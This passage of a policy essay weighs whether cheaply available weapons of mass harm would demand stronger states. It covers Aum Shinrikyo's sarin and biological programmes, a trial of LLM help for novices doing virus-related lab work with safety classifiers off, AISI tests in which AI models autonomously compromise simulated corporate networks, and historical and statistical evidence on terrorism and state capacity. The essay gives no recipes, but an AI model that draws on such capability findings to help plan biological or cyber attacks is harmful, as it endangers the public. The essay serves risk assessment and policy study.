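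On 20 March 1995 five members released a weaker, hastily made batch on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people. The official count of 6,252 injured mainly reflects compensation claims, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred people suffered serious physical harm. They also think a purer batch or better dispersal would have killed many more. The two attacks killed 21 people in total. The factory contributed to neither attack, and it alone had cost well over a million dollars per death.

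### How a religious body escaped attention

In April 1989 Aum applied to the Tokyo government for recognition as a religious corporation, which would bring tax privileges and legal protection against state interference. Officials refused at first because parents had complained about the treatment of their children. Members confronted the officials, demonstrated, and threatened to sue the governor. The government gave in that August, by which time the cult had committed its first murder.

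The police were reluctant to investigate religious groups. VICE traces this to the period before the war, when the security forces persecuted religious groups they saw as subversive. Their post-war successors did not want to appear to do the same. Danzig and his colleagues add that terrorism was a low priority and that the police were fragmented.

In November 1994 police took soil from outside the sarin factory and found chemical traces of its manufacture. But Japan had no law against making poison gas, so they needed evidence of a particular murder, assault or kidnapping. A fingerprint eventually linked a member to a kidnapping, and the police planned a raid for 22 March 1995. The cult found out and attacked the underground two days before. Japan had plenty of infrastructural power throughout, but it lacked a law that covered the case and police who were willing to look inside a religious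 compound.

Even this weak pressure disrupted the cult's weapons work. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, fearing a wider search, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. In January 1995, newspaper reports about the soil samples frightened the cult into destroying its stock of sarin, which is why the batch it used in March was of such poor quality.

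### Two readings of Aum

The Aum case confirms part of the intent premise, that some people want to kill strangers in very large numbers and can keep trying for years. Aum's leaders persisted despite accidents, repeated failures and the risk of execution. Danzig and his colleagues found no sign that any of them hesitated when the plans changed from killing particular enemies to killing people indiscriminately.

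It also shows that hands-on skill can matter a lot. A chemist with ordinary training could learn most of what he needed from published literature, but the biologists could not. Danzig and his colleagues compare growing microbes to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, which people learn only partly from books. At the study's launch, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Rosenau also takes the cult's failure, despite its money and motivation, as a sign that biological attacks on this scale are very demanding (*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, 2001).

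Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company could. It had to choose from the people it already trusted, so it put a virologist in charge of bacteria, and his high rank in the cult kept his programme going after it had failed. Any conspiracy has this problem, because bringing in more people adds skill but also makes it more likely that somebody will talk.

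Aum's failure is less reassuring if it was largely the group's own fault. Its leaders talked about plasma weapons and giant mirrors in space, insisted on building their own sprayers, and abandoned projects when they got bored. A more patient group might have done better with the same money. The cult's doctor, one of those interviewed, believes Aum could have mass-produced sarin with a few more years.

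Aum was also far larger than a few dozen people. Only about a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the attacks, but thousands of others supplied money, buildings, labour and legal cover, and the dozen would presumably have achieved less without them. What a small group could do today therefore depends a lot on whether newer technology can replace that support.

### Can AI teach the missing skill?

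Written knowledge is much easier to find than it was in 1990, and AI models can now explain it and answer questions about it. Whether they can also teach someone to do the laboratory work is a separate matter. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

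The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours every weekday. Using a harmless virus, each worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to ask for. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

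Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that AI helped beginners complete the sequence.

The trial was also unlikely to detect an effect unless it was very large. Its design was based on expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

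The intermediate results look better for AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people grew cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

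Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if the main difficulty is manual lab technique. The models also often made mistakes when people needed specific DNA sequences or reagents. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

A factor of 1.4 would not change the overall argument much, because the number of groups with the means to attack (*n* in the inequality) is uncertain by several powers of ten. The results without AI also matter. Five complete beginners got through the core tasks in eight weeks with neither a teacher nor an AI model. That is a small share, but it suggests that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than Aum's record implies. However, they had a laboratory and supplies that someone else had paid for, some of the tasks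 were simplified, and nobody had to join the steps together, produce large quantities, spread anything or hide from the police.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer tools designed for biology make fewer of the errors that held people back. They add that trained people can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. A small group with one competent biologist might therefore gain more from AI than 77 beginners did, but the trial did not test this.

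### Computer networks

The hands-on skill in hacking is mostly typing the right commands, so software can supply it directly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

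Later in 2026 AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI points out that capability jumped without a new model release. Figures like these may be out of date within months.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that they had no active defenders or security monitoring. The results show that an AI model can do work that would take an expert a day or two against a weakly protected network, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against a well-guarded one.

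Even so, the access premise looks better supported here than in any other field. Knowledge and skill have both become easy to acquire, attackers need hardly any materials, and software is free to copy and travels over the internet, so production and delivery are easy too. But attackers can cause economic damage, even bankrupt a company, much more easily than they can turn a computer failure into deaths. To kill thousands of people, they would have to disable something those people physically depend on, such as hospitals, water or power in winter, and keep it disabled while engineers try to restore it. No known cyberattack has killed people on anything like that scale.

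### Drones and home-made guns

Drones and guns, by contrast, kill directly but usually only a few people at a time. A consumer drone costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Islamic State dropped grenades from such drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and insurgents and drug cartels elsewhere have copied the tactic. One of the deadliest drone attacks killed more than 80 people at a military academy's graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria, in October 2023. The government blamed insurgents, but no group claimed responsibility.

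If each drone killed an average of two people, a group would need 500 drones to kill a thousand. An attack of that size currently takes a lot of money and many operators, and somebody would probably notice the preparations. Autonomous drones would remove the need for most of the operators, so the number of operators is the requirement most likely to change. A drone could also carry a deadlier weapon than a grenade, but the attacker would first have to obtain one.

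Home-made guns make it easier to get a weapon in places that restrict them. Rebels in Myanmar have fought with 3D-printed carbines since the 2021 coup. In 2022 a man with a home-made gun killed Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister of Japan, which has some of the strictest gun laws in the world. These weapons matter for assassinations and insurgencies, but they do not raise the number of people one attacker can kill. Factory-made guns are generally more reliable. In Halle, Germany, in 2019, an attacker's home-made guns kept jamming, and he killed two people. In the deadliest shooting by a lone gunman in the United States, in Las Vegas in 2017, the attacker killed 60 people with rifles he had bought legally.

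The table sets these fields beside nuclear weapons, where the shortage of material described earlier still applies.

| Field | What has become cheap | What is still hard | Could a small group kill thousands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Written knowledge, some troubleshooting | Dangerous organisms, hands-on skill, production | Yes, and far more with a contagious pathogen, but none is known to have come close |
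| Chemistry | Knowledge, small batches for a trained chemist | Large-scale production, delivery | Perhaps; Aum's deadliest attack killed 13 |
| Computer networks | Almost everything | Turning disruption into deaths | Only indirectly |
| Drones | Aircraft and control | Large numbers at once | Not at present, unless they carry something worse |
| Home-made guns | Designs and manufacture | Reliability | No |
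| Nuclear weapons | Basic physics | Weapons-grade material | Yes, but the material is out of reach |

The premise of widespread access is therefore only partly true. The capabilities that have become cheapest mostly cause disruption or kill dozens of people, while those that could kill thousands or millions still depend on something scarce. Biology is the most worrying of these because a contagious disease would spread by itself, so an attacker would have much less to produce and deliver. The main obstacles would be obtaining the dangerous organism and having the skill to handle it.

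### Who would want to?

The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to describe the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual by asking who would destroy humanity if they could do it by pressing a button. Some are apocalyptic believers, who expect a better world to follow the end of this one. Some are radical environmentalists who regard humanity as a disease of the planet. Others reason that life contains so much suffering that ending it would be kinder. The rest have personal motives, like a school shooter who would gladly kill everyone else along with himself.

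Real people fit all of these descriptions to some extent, but they differ in what they could do. Aum was the first kind, and its members' shared belief gave it the money and patience for a long project. People who want to end suffering rarely turn to violence, though in May 2025 a man with such views set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. School shooters are more common. They usually act alone, and few have the training for a long technical project, so they would become a threat on this scale only if the weapon were quick and easy to make.

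Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, falls somewhere between a political terrorist and a loner. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons, particularly anthrax, though no evidence has emerged that he ever had any. His case suggests that more people would like such weapons than have tried to make them.

Torres's categories don't indicate how many people belong to each. The best available evidence on that is the record of what terrorists have done.

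### Forty years of attacks

Deaths from terrorism follow a lopsided pattern. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) analyses 13,274 fatal attacks over forty years, of which 994 (7.5 per cent) killed at least ten people. Among those, the number of deaths roughly follows a power law, in which the probability of an attack with *x* deaths is proportional to

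*x*^(−α).

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) gives α as 2.4 ± 0.2 and describes the pattern as largely stable from 1968 to 2008 despite great changes in world politics.

For an attack that killed at least ten people, this means the chance that it killed at least *x* is (*x*/10)^(−1.4), or about 4 per cent for a hundred deaths and 0.16 per cent for a thousand. With 994 such attacks, the formula predicts about 40 with a hundred or more deaths and one or two with a thousand or more. It also implies that the deadliest 4 per cent account for about 40 per cent of all the deaths, so judging terrorism by the typical attack would miss much of the harm.

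The attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, were unusual, but the pattern of terrorist attacks gave reason to think one that large was possible. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset and colleagues, 2007) finds that small and large attacks are consistent with a single distribution, so the large ones need no separate explanation. On the figures above, the expected number of attacks with 3,000 or more deaths in forty years is about 0.34, which gives a 29 per cent chance of at least one. The chance is 10 per cent if α is 2.6 and 65 per cent if it is 2.2.

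The same formula gives about a one in 10,000 chance, over forty years, of an attack that kills a million people. That figure deserves very little trust, because it extends the curve to attacks more than three hundred times deadlier than any in the data, and small changes in α raise or lower it tenfold. The fit is imperfect even for ordinary attacks. A single power law covering every fatal attack would predict that 4 per cent kill ten or more people, but the actual share is 7.5 per cent.

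The extrapolation also assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue unchanged. The 2009 model offers one explanation, in which terrorist cells merge and break up over time and larger cells carry out deadlier attacks. In the model, very deadly attacks are rare because very large cells are rare. If this explanation is right, terrorists face the same limit as Hobbes's weak man, who had to recruit an army before he could threaten a town. A weapon that let six people kill as many as six thousand could would break the link between group size and deaths, and forty years of stable data would then be a much less reliable guide to future attacks.

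### Why rarity is weak evidence

Another explanation for why mass-casualty attacks are rare is that most terrorists don't want them. The analyst Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists want a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead, since they are usually seeking concessions or recruits, and a massacre can make both harder to get. If this is the main reason, wider access would change little, because such groups wouldn't use the new weapons.

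Another explanation is that attackers take the easiest route. Danzig and his colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. An angry man who wants to act this month will choose a bomb or a gun. Skill and murderous intent also seldom occur in the same person, partly because people with years of scientific training tend to have careers and families to lose. Both factors depend on access as much as intent, and they would matter less as the weapons became easier to make.

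Nobody knows how much of the rarity each explanation accounts for, and too few people have ever had the means for us to tell from the record. Suppose 10,000 people have had them and none has used them. If each would do so with probability *q*, the chance of a clean record is (1−*q*)^10,000, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *q* is below about 3 in 10,000. The record is therefore compatible with any *q* from zero to about 3 in 10,000, and the upper figure would produce about 300 attackers once a million people had the means.

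Those 10,000 people would mostly be professionals whom employers had selected and colleagues could observe, so they would not be a random sample either. Even this screening can fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he died before any trial. People who gained the same ability from cheap equipment and an AI model would not have been screened at all.

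Evidence about intent is better where access is already wide. More than a billion people can drive, and the use of vehicles to attack crowds has been widely known since at least 2016, when a man in a truck killed 86 people in Nice. Even if a hundred drivers a year attempted something similar, that would be one in ten million. This rate seems a more useful starting point for *q* than the absence of biological attacks, because so many people have had the opportunity.

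It could still be too high or too low. A truck attack takes almost no preparation, so the share of people who would persist through months of difficult work should be lower. But someone who finds a truck attack pointless might be drawn to a weapon that could change the world. Danzig and his colleagues found no strategy behind Aum's choice of weapons and thought its leaders were simply attracted to the technology.

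If one in ten million people able to release a deadly contagious pathogen tried to do so each year, a million such people would produce one attempt per decade, and ten million would produce one a year. Yearly serious attempts to start a pandemic would be much harder to live with than the occasional truck attacks countries already face, even if most attempts failed as badly as Aum's did.

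## Did cheap weapons strengthen or weaken states in the past?

People imagined an easily made atomic bomb long before Bostrom did. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published two months after Hiroshima, the British writer George Orwell recalled that many people had expected splitting the atom to put a devastating weapon within almost everyone's reach. They feared that "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might blow up civilisation at any moment. Orwell thought the state would have lost much of its power over the individual if such a weapon had been so easy to make, but the bomb turned out to need an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage.

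Bostrom argues that people would need a much stronger state if bombs were easy to make. Orwell wrote that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock "might well have plunged us back into barbarism", or might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. Both could be right, since people can badly need a state that cannot be built. The five premises do not cover whether a stronger state would appear, but there is some historical evidence on that.

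### Orwell's rule

Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because almost any country could make muskets. Rifles were harder to make but easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for their independence. He believed that every later advance in weaponry had favoured the state.

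The idea is much older than Orwell. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, trace it to Aristotle, who linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy. They also cite a different argument from the sociologist Stanislav Andreski, that cheap rifles made it worthwhile for rulers to conscript huge armies, which pushed those rulers towards granting political rights.

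Orwell argues that common people gain because they can rebel, while Andreski argues that they gain because their rulers need them as soldiers. Andreski's mechanism has no obvious counterpart for home-made pathogens, because a government needs many soldiers to use its rifles but has no similar need for amateur virologists.

### Why muskets helped kings

Gunpowder fits Orwell's argument poorly. Muskets were cheap, but Europe's heavily taxing states appeared in the same centuries that muskets spread. Between 1500 and the 1780s, the English government's revenue per head rose from about 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages to 15.5.

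Part of the explanation is that muskets favored large armies. Hariri and Wingender point out in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that muskets took little training but worked best when soldiers fired them in volleys, so winning required a large army and officials to collect taxes, recruit soldiers and supply them. *The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"* (1993) adds a mathematical reason. When every soldier can fire on any enemy soldier, an army's capability grows with the square of its size. An army of 2,000 is therefore four times as capable as an equally well-armed army of 1,000. In the standard version of this model, the larger army would wipe out the smaller one and lose only about 270 men.

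So the price of a force that can win with a weapon is what matters, not the price of a single weapon, and for muskets that price was high. This is a serious problem for Orwell's classification, though not for his underlying idea. A weapon that kills by surprise is very different, because an attacker whose victims never fire back gains nothing from having a large army.

### When war builds states

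The best-known account of how European states grew comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". Medieval kings relied on vassals for much of their defence, and in return the vassals could take what they wanted from the local population. As war grew more expensive, kings needed more money than this arrangement could provide, so they began to tax and administer people directly. States that did this well conquered their neighbours and used the proceeds to fight more wars. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and about 25 in 1918.

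However, there had been plenty of war before 1500, and it had not usually produced such states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, try to explain why with a model of two rulers. Each ruler decides how much of his country to bring under central taxation, which is costly because local power holders resist. Then there may be a war. If the two armies are the same size, the chance that ruler *H* beats ruler *F* is

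*R*<sub>H</sub>^*λ* / (*R*<sub>H</sub>^*λ* + *R*<sub>F</sub>^*λ*),

where *R* is each ruler's revenue and *λ* measures how much money matters in war. If *λ* is zero, a ruler with twice his rival's revenue still wins only half the time. If *λ* is 1, he wins two times in three, and if it is 3, eight times in nine.

War affects the value of an extra pound of revenue in three ways. It helps the ruler to win, which is worth *λ*/2 to him. He loses it to the enemy half the time, which costs 1/2. And the war itself consumes a year's revenue, which costs 1. Adding these up and allowing for the chance of war, *θ*, gives the revenue that two evenly matched rulers will choose to build:

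*R* = (1/*c*) × [1 + (*θ*/4)(*λ* − 3)],

where *c* measures how strongly local power holders resist. In a peaceful world *R* would be 1/*c*. If war is as likely as not and *λ* is 1, the danger of war reduces state-building by a quarter. If *λ* is 4, the same danger increases it by an eighth. (The formula is secure only when *λ* is at most 1. Above that a stable outcome may not exist, so Gennaioli and Voth use a simplified version of the model to study expensive wars.)

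When war is cheap, a greater threat of war leads to a weaker state, because a rich treasury attracts attackers without doing much to stop them. The model predicts that the poorer ruler will start the wars, since he has a decent chance of winning and a lot to gain.

When money decides wars, the prediction is that rulers of united countries build up their states quickly, while rulers of divided ones see that they can't keep up and stop trying. In Poland, a single objection in the assembly of nobles could block a reform. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5 per cent of England's in 1780, and its neighbours divided the country among themselves.

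### What 374 battles can show

To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won fewer than half of them, and being much richer did not help. After 1650, the richer side won more often than its opponent, and its advantage grew with the gap in revenue.

The model predicts this pattern, but there is less evidence for it than the number of battles suggests. The statistical comparison uses only 38 battles from before 1650, against 215 from afterwards. The estimated effect of money is 0.45 in the first period and 0.62 in the second, with margins of error so wide that the true effect could easily have stayed the same. The claim that money came to matter more therefore relies heavily on the simpler comparison of who won.

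The tax records add some support. Before 1650, states whose neighbours were often at war increased their revenue more slowly than average, whether they were united or divided. After 1650, this remained true of divided states, but united ones increased theirs slightly faster than average. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, and that they have not shown causation. European states were changing in many other ways in these centuries, and trade was growing.

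### The small states that survived

If expensive war selected for large states, small ones should have disappeared. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) tested this by mapping every European state from 1100 to 1790, including the tiny ones that earlier studies left out. He counted a territory as a state if it had its own executive, could collect taxes and was not under foreign occupation.

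The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, which is smaller than many modern cities. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, a fairly large one (at the 75th percentile of size) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a fairly small one (at the 25th). Abramson found no sign that this changed when gunpowder transformed warfare.

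His explanation is trade. Towns grew rich along a belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and rich towns could hire soldiers. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. To separate cause from effect, he uses climate shifts that made some regions better at growing wheat and so better able to support towns. He finds that the growth of towns led to small independent states.

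Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, defend Tilly using much of the same data as Abramson. They object that Abramson's approach gives too much weight to tiny states and never links borders to actual wars. They instead measure the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state, which rose from 9 per cent in 1490 to 23 per cent in 1790. They also match border changes with 346 wars between states, and find that large states grew much faster when at war. Prussia took most of its new land by force, though France gained slightly more in peace than in war.

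Both results can be true at once. Suppose one empire covers half of a continent and 200 statelets share the rest equally. The median state holds 0.25 per cent of the land, but two random places have about a 25 per cent chance of being in the same state. Europe was somewhat like this, with a few great powers and many tiny principalities. War seems to have made the big states bigger, but the evidence that it eliminated the small ones is weaker. Cederman and colleagues found only limited support for their prediction that losing territory in war leads to losing more.

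A state's size is also a poor measure of what the argument about small groups requires. Venice was small, but it could tax and organise its people better than most kingdoms. Abramson's evidence counts against the idea that expensive weapons require large states, but it is compatible with Gennaioli and Voth's claim that such weapons favour states with money.

### City walls

Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. Medieval city walls were tall and thin, and they usually kept attackers out. Cannon could knock them down, and for decades nobody had a good defense. From about 1525, Italian engineers settled on low, thick walls backed with earth, which could absorb cannon fire but were extremely expensive. Siena began building them in 1553 to keep out the Florentines. It finished them in time but had too little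 money left to pay enough soldiers to defend them, and it soon surrendered.

A group of cities could save money by fortifying only those near the border, since an invading army would have to get past them first. But the interior cities would be tempted to let the border cities pay. Leagues of independent cities handled this badly. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, won territory from Denmark and later gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to protect it. A king could make every city contribute. Cities rich enough to pay for their own walls could stay independent for longer, which would explain Abramson's survivors.

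Using records of more than 6,000 European towns and cities, Mangini and Petroff find that walls built to resist cannon were more common near borders, while earlier walls were spread more evenly. Before gunpowder, cities were more likely to build walls if they had limestone nearby. After gunpowder, nearby limestone no longer made a difference, as one would expect if states paid for the walls and chose the sites for military reasons. The paper is a draft, and although the pattern fits its theory, other explanations are possible. For example, kings might have absorbed the cities for some unrelated reason, such as a royal marriage, and then fortified their borders for their own purposes.

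### Tanks for dictators

The nineteenth and twentieth centuries are a better test of the other half of Orwell's rule, that expensive weapons favour despots. Hariri and Wingender recorded when each country adopted 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. Breech-loading rifles reached nearly every state within a few years of Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866. Tanks and jet fighters had not reached every country fifty years after their introduction, probably because they cost much more.

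Still, weapons spread faster than economic development. Western European countries industrialised and acquired modern weapons at about the same time, so their rulers and middle classes grew stronger together. Elsewhere, governments could import such weapons long before their countries industrialised. An autocrat with tanks needs only a small, loyal force to clear a square full of protesters. Hariri and Wingender find that, at similar levels of income, autocracies with better weapons than the median autocracy are half as likely as other autocracies to become democracies. Popular resistance makes democratisation more likely, but only in countries whose weapons are no more advanced than their economies.

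This comparison does not prove that the tanks are responsible, because an autocrat who expects a revolt may buy more of them. But *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) analyses all independent countries from 1820 to 2010 and concludes that the spread of these weapons held democracy back.

They also find that governments whose weapons were more advanced than their economies had more corrupt and less competent bureaucracies, and put less effort into things like censuses. A ruler who can rely on imported weapons does not need a mass army, or the officials to tax and count the people who would serve in it. In Mann's terms, the weapons increased despotic power and reduced the pressure to build infrastructural power. Stopping small groups depends more on infrastructural power, because the state has to find them first, and a tank that can clear a square doesn't help it find six people in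 a rented laboratory.

### Guns without violence

Cheap small arms often spread without causing trouble for governments, contrary to what Orwell's rule suggests. Marsh (2018), in *The Availability Puzzle*, finds that the global distribution of weapons does not help explain the distribution of violence. Some of the most peaceful countries have heavily armed civilians, and armed conflicts begin where weapons are comparatively scarce.

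Marsh resolves the puzzle by arguing that most people who own weapons do not want to attack anyone. Marsh adds that groups that do want to fight can usually smuggle weapons, steal them from the state or get them from a foreign backer, even if few of their neighbours own a gun.

This supports treating access and intent as separate premises. But it is only limited reassurance about more destructive weapons, because a country with millions of gun owners can look peaceful only while the few who turn violent each kill a handful of people. The comparison between countries may also be misleading, because good government may be part of the reason some countries can allow many guns without much harm.

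### Needing a state and getting one

Cheap weapons can therefore increase the need for a strong state while reducing the supply, because a state that is easy to attack finds it harder to form, raise money or survive. Gennaioli and Voth note that hunter-gatherers suffered high rates of violent death without building states to any real extent. By Hobbes's reasoning, those people needed a sovereign as much as anyone ever has. (They also lacked much that a tax collector could take, so cheap weapons are only one possible reason.)

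This gap affects the inequality set out earlier, which counts the deaths that a stronger state would prevent as though people could have that state by deciding to. If an attempt to build it succeeds with probability *b*, the expected benefit is only *b* times as large, but citizens may bear much of the burden, *C*, even if the attempt fails. As the imported tanks illustrate, a government that tries to get better at finding attackers might only become more able to frighten its citizens.

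The need for a strong state can sometimes produce one. In Tilly's account, nobody had to plan the modern state, because rulers who failed to build one lost land to rulers who succeeded. If Abramson is right about small states, this process was weaker than Tilly thought, and it would be weaker still when the threat comes from small groups. A terrorist cell doesn't annex the country it attacks and govern it better. A contagious disease would also reach well-policed countries, so good policing gives them much less of an advantage over rivals. Voters and officials would have to choose a stronger state deliberately, which requires them to see the danger and agree on what to do about it.

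### From battlefields to surprise attacks

All of this evidence concerns weapons for fighting armies or crowds, and some of it applies poorly to weapons that kill by surprise. Soldiers usually want to take something and keep it, so they have to defeat the other side and stay. A group that only wants to destroy can ignore the square law and the cost of an army. The cheap weapons Orwell described also armed many people against a few rulers, whereas a home-made pathogen would give a few people power over everyone else, including the common people Orwell hoped would have a chance.

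Rulers in early modern Europe also had frequent practice at war. At least one great power was at war in about 95 per cent of the years between 1500 and 1700, so kings soon learned when their methods failed. Governments would learn far less from rare catastrophic attacks and would suffer much more harm in the process.

The lesson of the city walls carries over better. Countries that rely on one another for protection against a pathogen are also tempted to let others pay. Their problem is harder because the pathogen doesn't have to cross any particular border first, and no king can make every country contribute.

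The most important difference may be that the rulers of 1500 had to build their states almost from nothing, while many governments today already have plenty of infrastructural power. Cheap weapons would have to wear down existing capacity, which is probably harder than preventing it from growing. Whether governments would respond by adding to that capacity depends on something like *λ*, the extent to which money buys security. If laboratory inspections and detection equipment reliably prevent attacks, rich and united countries have good reason to pay for them, as they did for armies after 1650. But poor or divided countries might give up, as Poland did, and an attacker could then work from one of them.

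## How well do capable states stop small groups?

Rich countries have good reason to pay for inspections and detection equipment only if these stop attacks, as the efficacy premise assumes. One way to test that premise is to compare how much terrorism different countries suffer. *State Capacity and Terrorism* (Hendrix and Young, 2014) does this for about 130 countries between 1980 and 2007.

The study measures two kinds of state capacity. Administrative capacity is the ability to collect and manage information, which is close to Mann's infrastructural power. The study derives it from expert ratings of each country's bureaucracy (for instance, whether it recruits on merit), courts and respect for the law. Military capacity combines the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier. The two capacities tend to rise together, but Russia and Egypt have strong armies and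 fairly weak bureaucracies, while Costa Rica has a capable bureaucracy and no army. The table shows the average number of terrorist attacks per country per year from 1984 to 2006.

| | Low military capacity | High military capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Low administrative capacity | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| High administrative capacity | 2.0 | 17.9 |

Large countries have more soldiers and more terrorists, so these averages could mislead. Hendrix and Young therefore control for population, income, civil war, democracy and past attacks. With those controls, a rise of one standard deviation in administrative capacity, roughly the difference between the Philippines in 2006 and France in 2001, is associated with 28 per cent fewer attacks. A similar rise in military capacity, from Kenya's level to Iran's, is associated with 60 per cent more attacks. In a second database, which covers only international terrorism,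 the figures are about 23 per cent fewer attacks for administrative capacity and 53 per cent more for military capacity.

Effects in this kind of model multiply, so a country that rose one standard deviation on both scales would be expected to have about 15 per cent more attacks (0.717 × 1.598 ≈ 1.15). Simply making the state "stronger" is therefore a poor recommendation.

The administrative effect may be smaller than 28 per cent. It was 52 per cent before the full set of controls was added, and unmeasured differences might reduce it further. The ratings are also slightly circular, since experts who have just seen a wave of bombings may mark a country down for law and order. Hendrix and Young also tried a measure that doesn't rely on expert opinion of the government, which compares the share of the population working in the taxed economy with the share one would expect. With this measure,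 the effect was about half as large.

The study also provides some evidence on whether a state must be free of constraints from courts and parliaments to be effective. In the broader of its two databases, governments that faced more constraints suffered more attacks. (The article's text seems to describe this result the wrong way round.) The other database showed no clear difference. This is weak support for unchecked power, because dictatorships may admit to fewer attacks.

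Even the full 28 per cent reduction is far below the 99.9 per cent that some of Bostrom's scenarios require. It is still worthwhile against ordinary terrorism, which accounts for most of the attacks in the data.

### Why an army might bring more terrorism

Hendrix and Young begin their explanation with the old idea that terrorism is a weapon of the weak. A group that cannot hope to beat an army in the open may bomb trains or take hostages instead, so a stronger army pushes its opponents towards terrorism. Better administration helps the police find such groups. It also lets a government provide services and keep its side of a bargain, so fewer people have a reason to fight.

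Russia's powerful army did not stop attacks by small groups. After it retook Grozny, the Chechen capital, in 2000, Chechen militants turned increasingly to civilian targets, including a Moscow theatre in 2002 and a school in Beslan in 2004. Meanwhile, the security service and the interior ministry were failing to share information. France also has a powerful army, but it had learned in Algeria that force alone could lose a war. After a series of bombings in 1986, it set up a central system in which specialist magistrates investigate terrorism and can talk to the intelligence services. France has suffered far fewer attacks than Russia.

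However, the weapon-of-the-weak idea may be wrong. Fortna (2023) tested it in *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?* In a summary for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, she reports that she examined every rebel organisation from 1970 to 2013, measured strength in many ways, and found virtually no evidence that weaker groups were more likely to use terrorism. If so, something else must explain why well-armed states suffer more of it. Large armies may anger people, or governments that expect trouble may build large armies. Hendrix and Young found that past attacks hardly predicted later changes in capacity. This counts against the idea that governments build up their armies in response to attacks, but they can also do so before any attacks occur.

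This dispute matters less to the argument about cheap weapons than it might seem, because six people with a pathogen would not fight even a weakened army in the open.

### Who notices a plot

Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, studied 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets and concluded that most failed because police or intelligence officers got precise information about a particular group's plan, usually from routine work at home rather than from spies abroad. After an attack, investigators usually discover that the government already held several pieces of relevant information, and critics complain that nobody put them together. Dahl considers this the wrong lesson because analysts seldom uncover a plot by linking faint clues.

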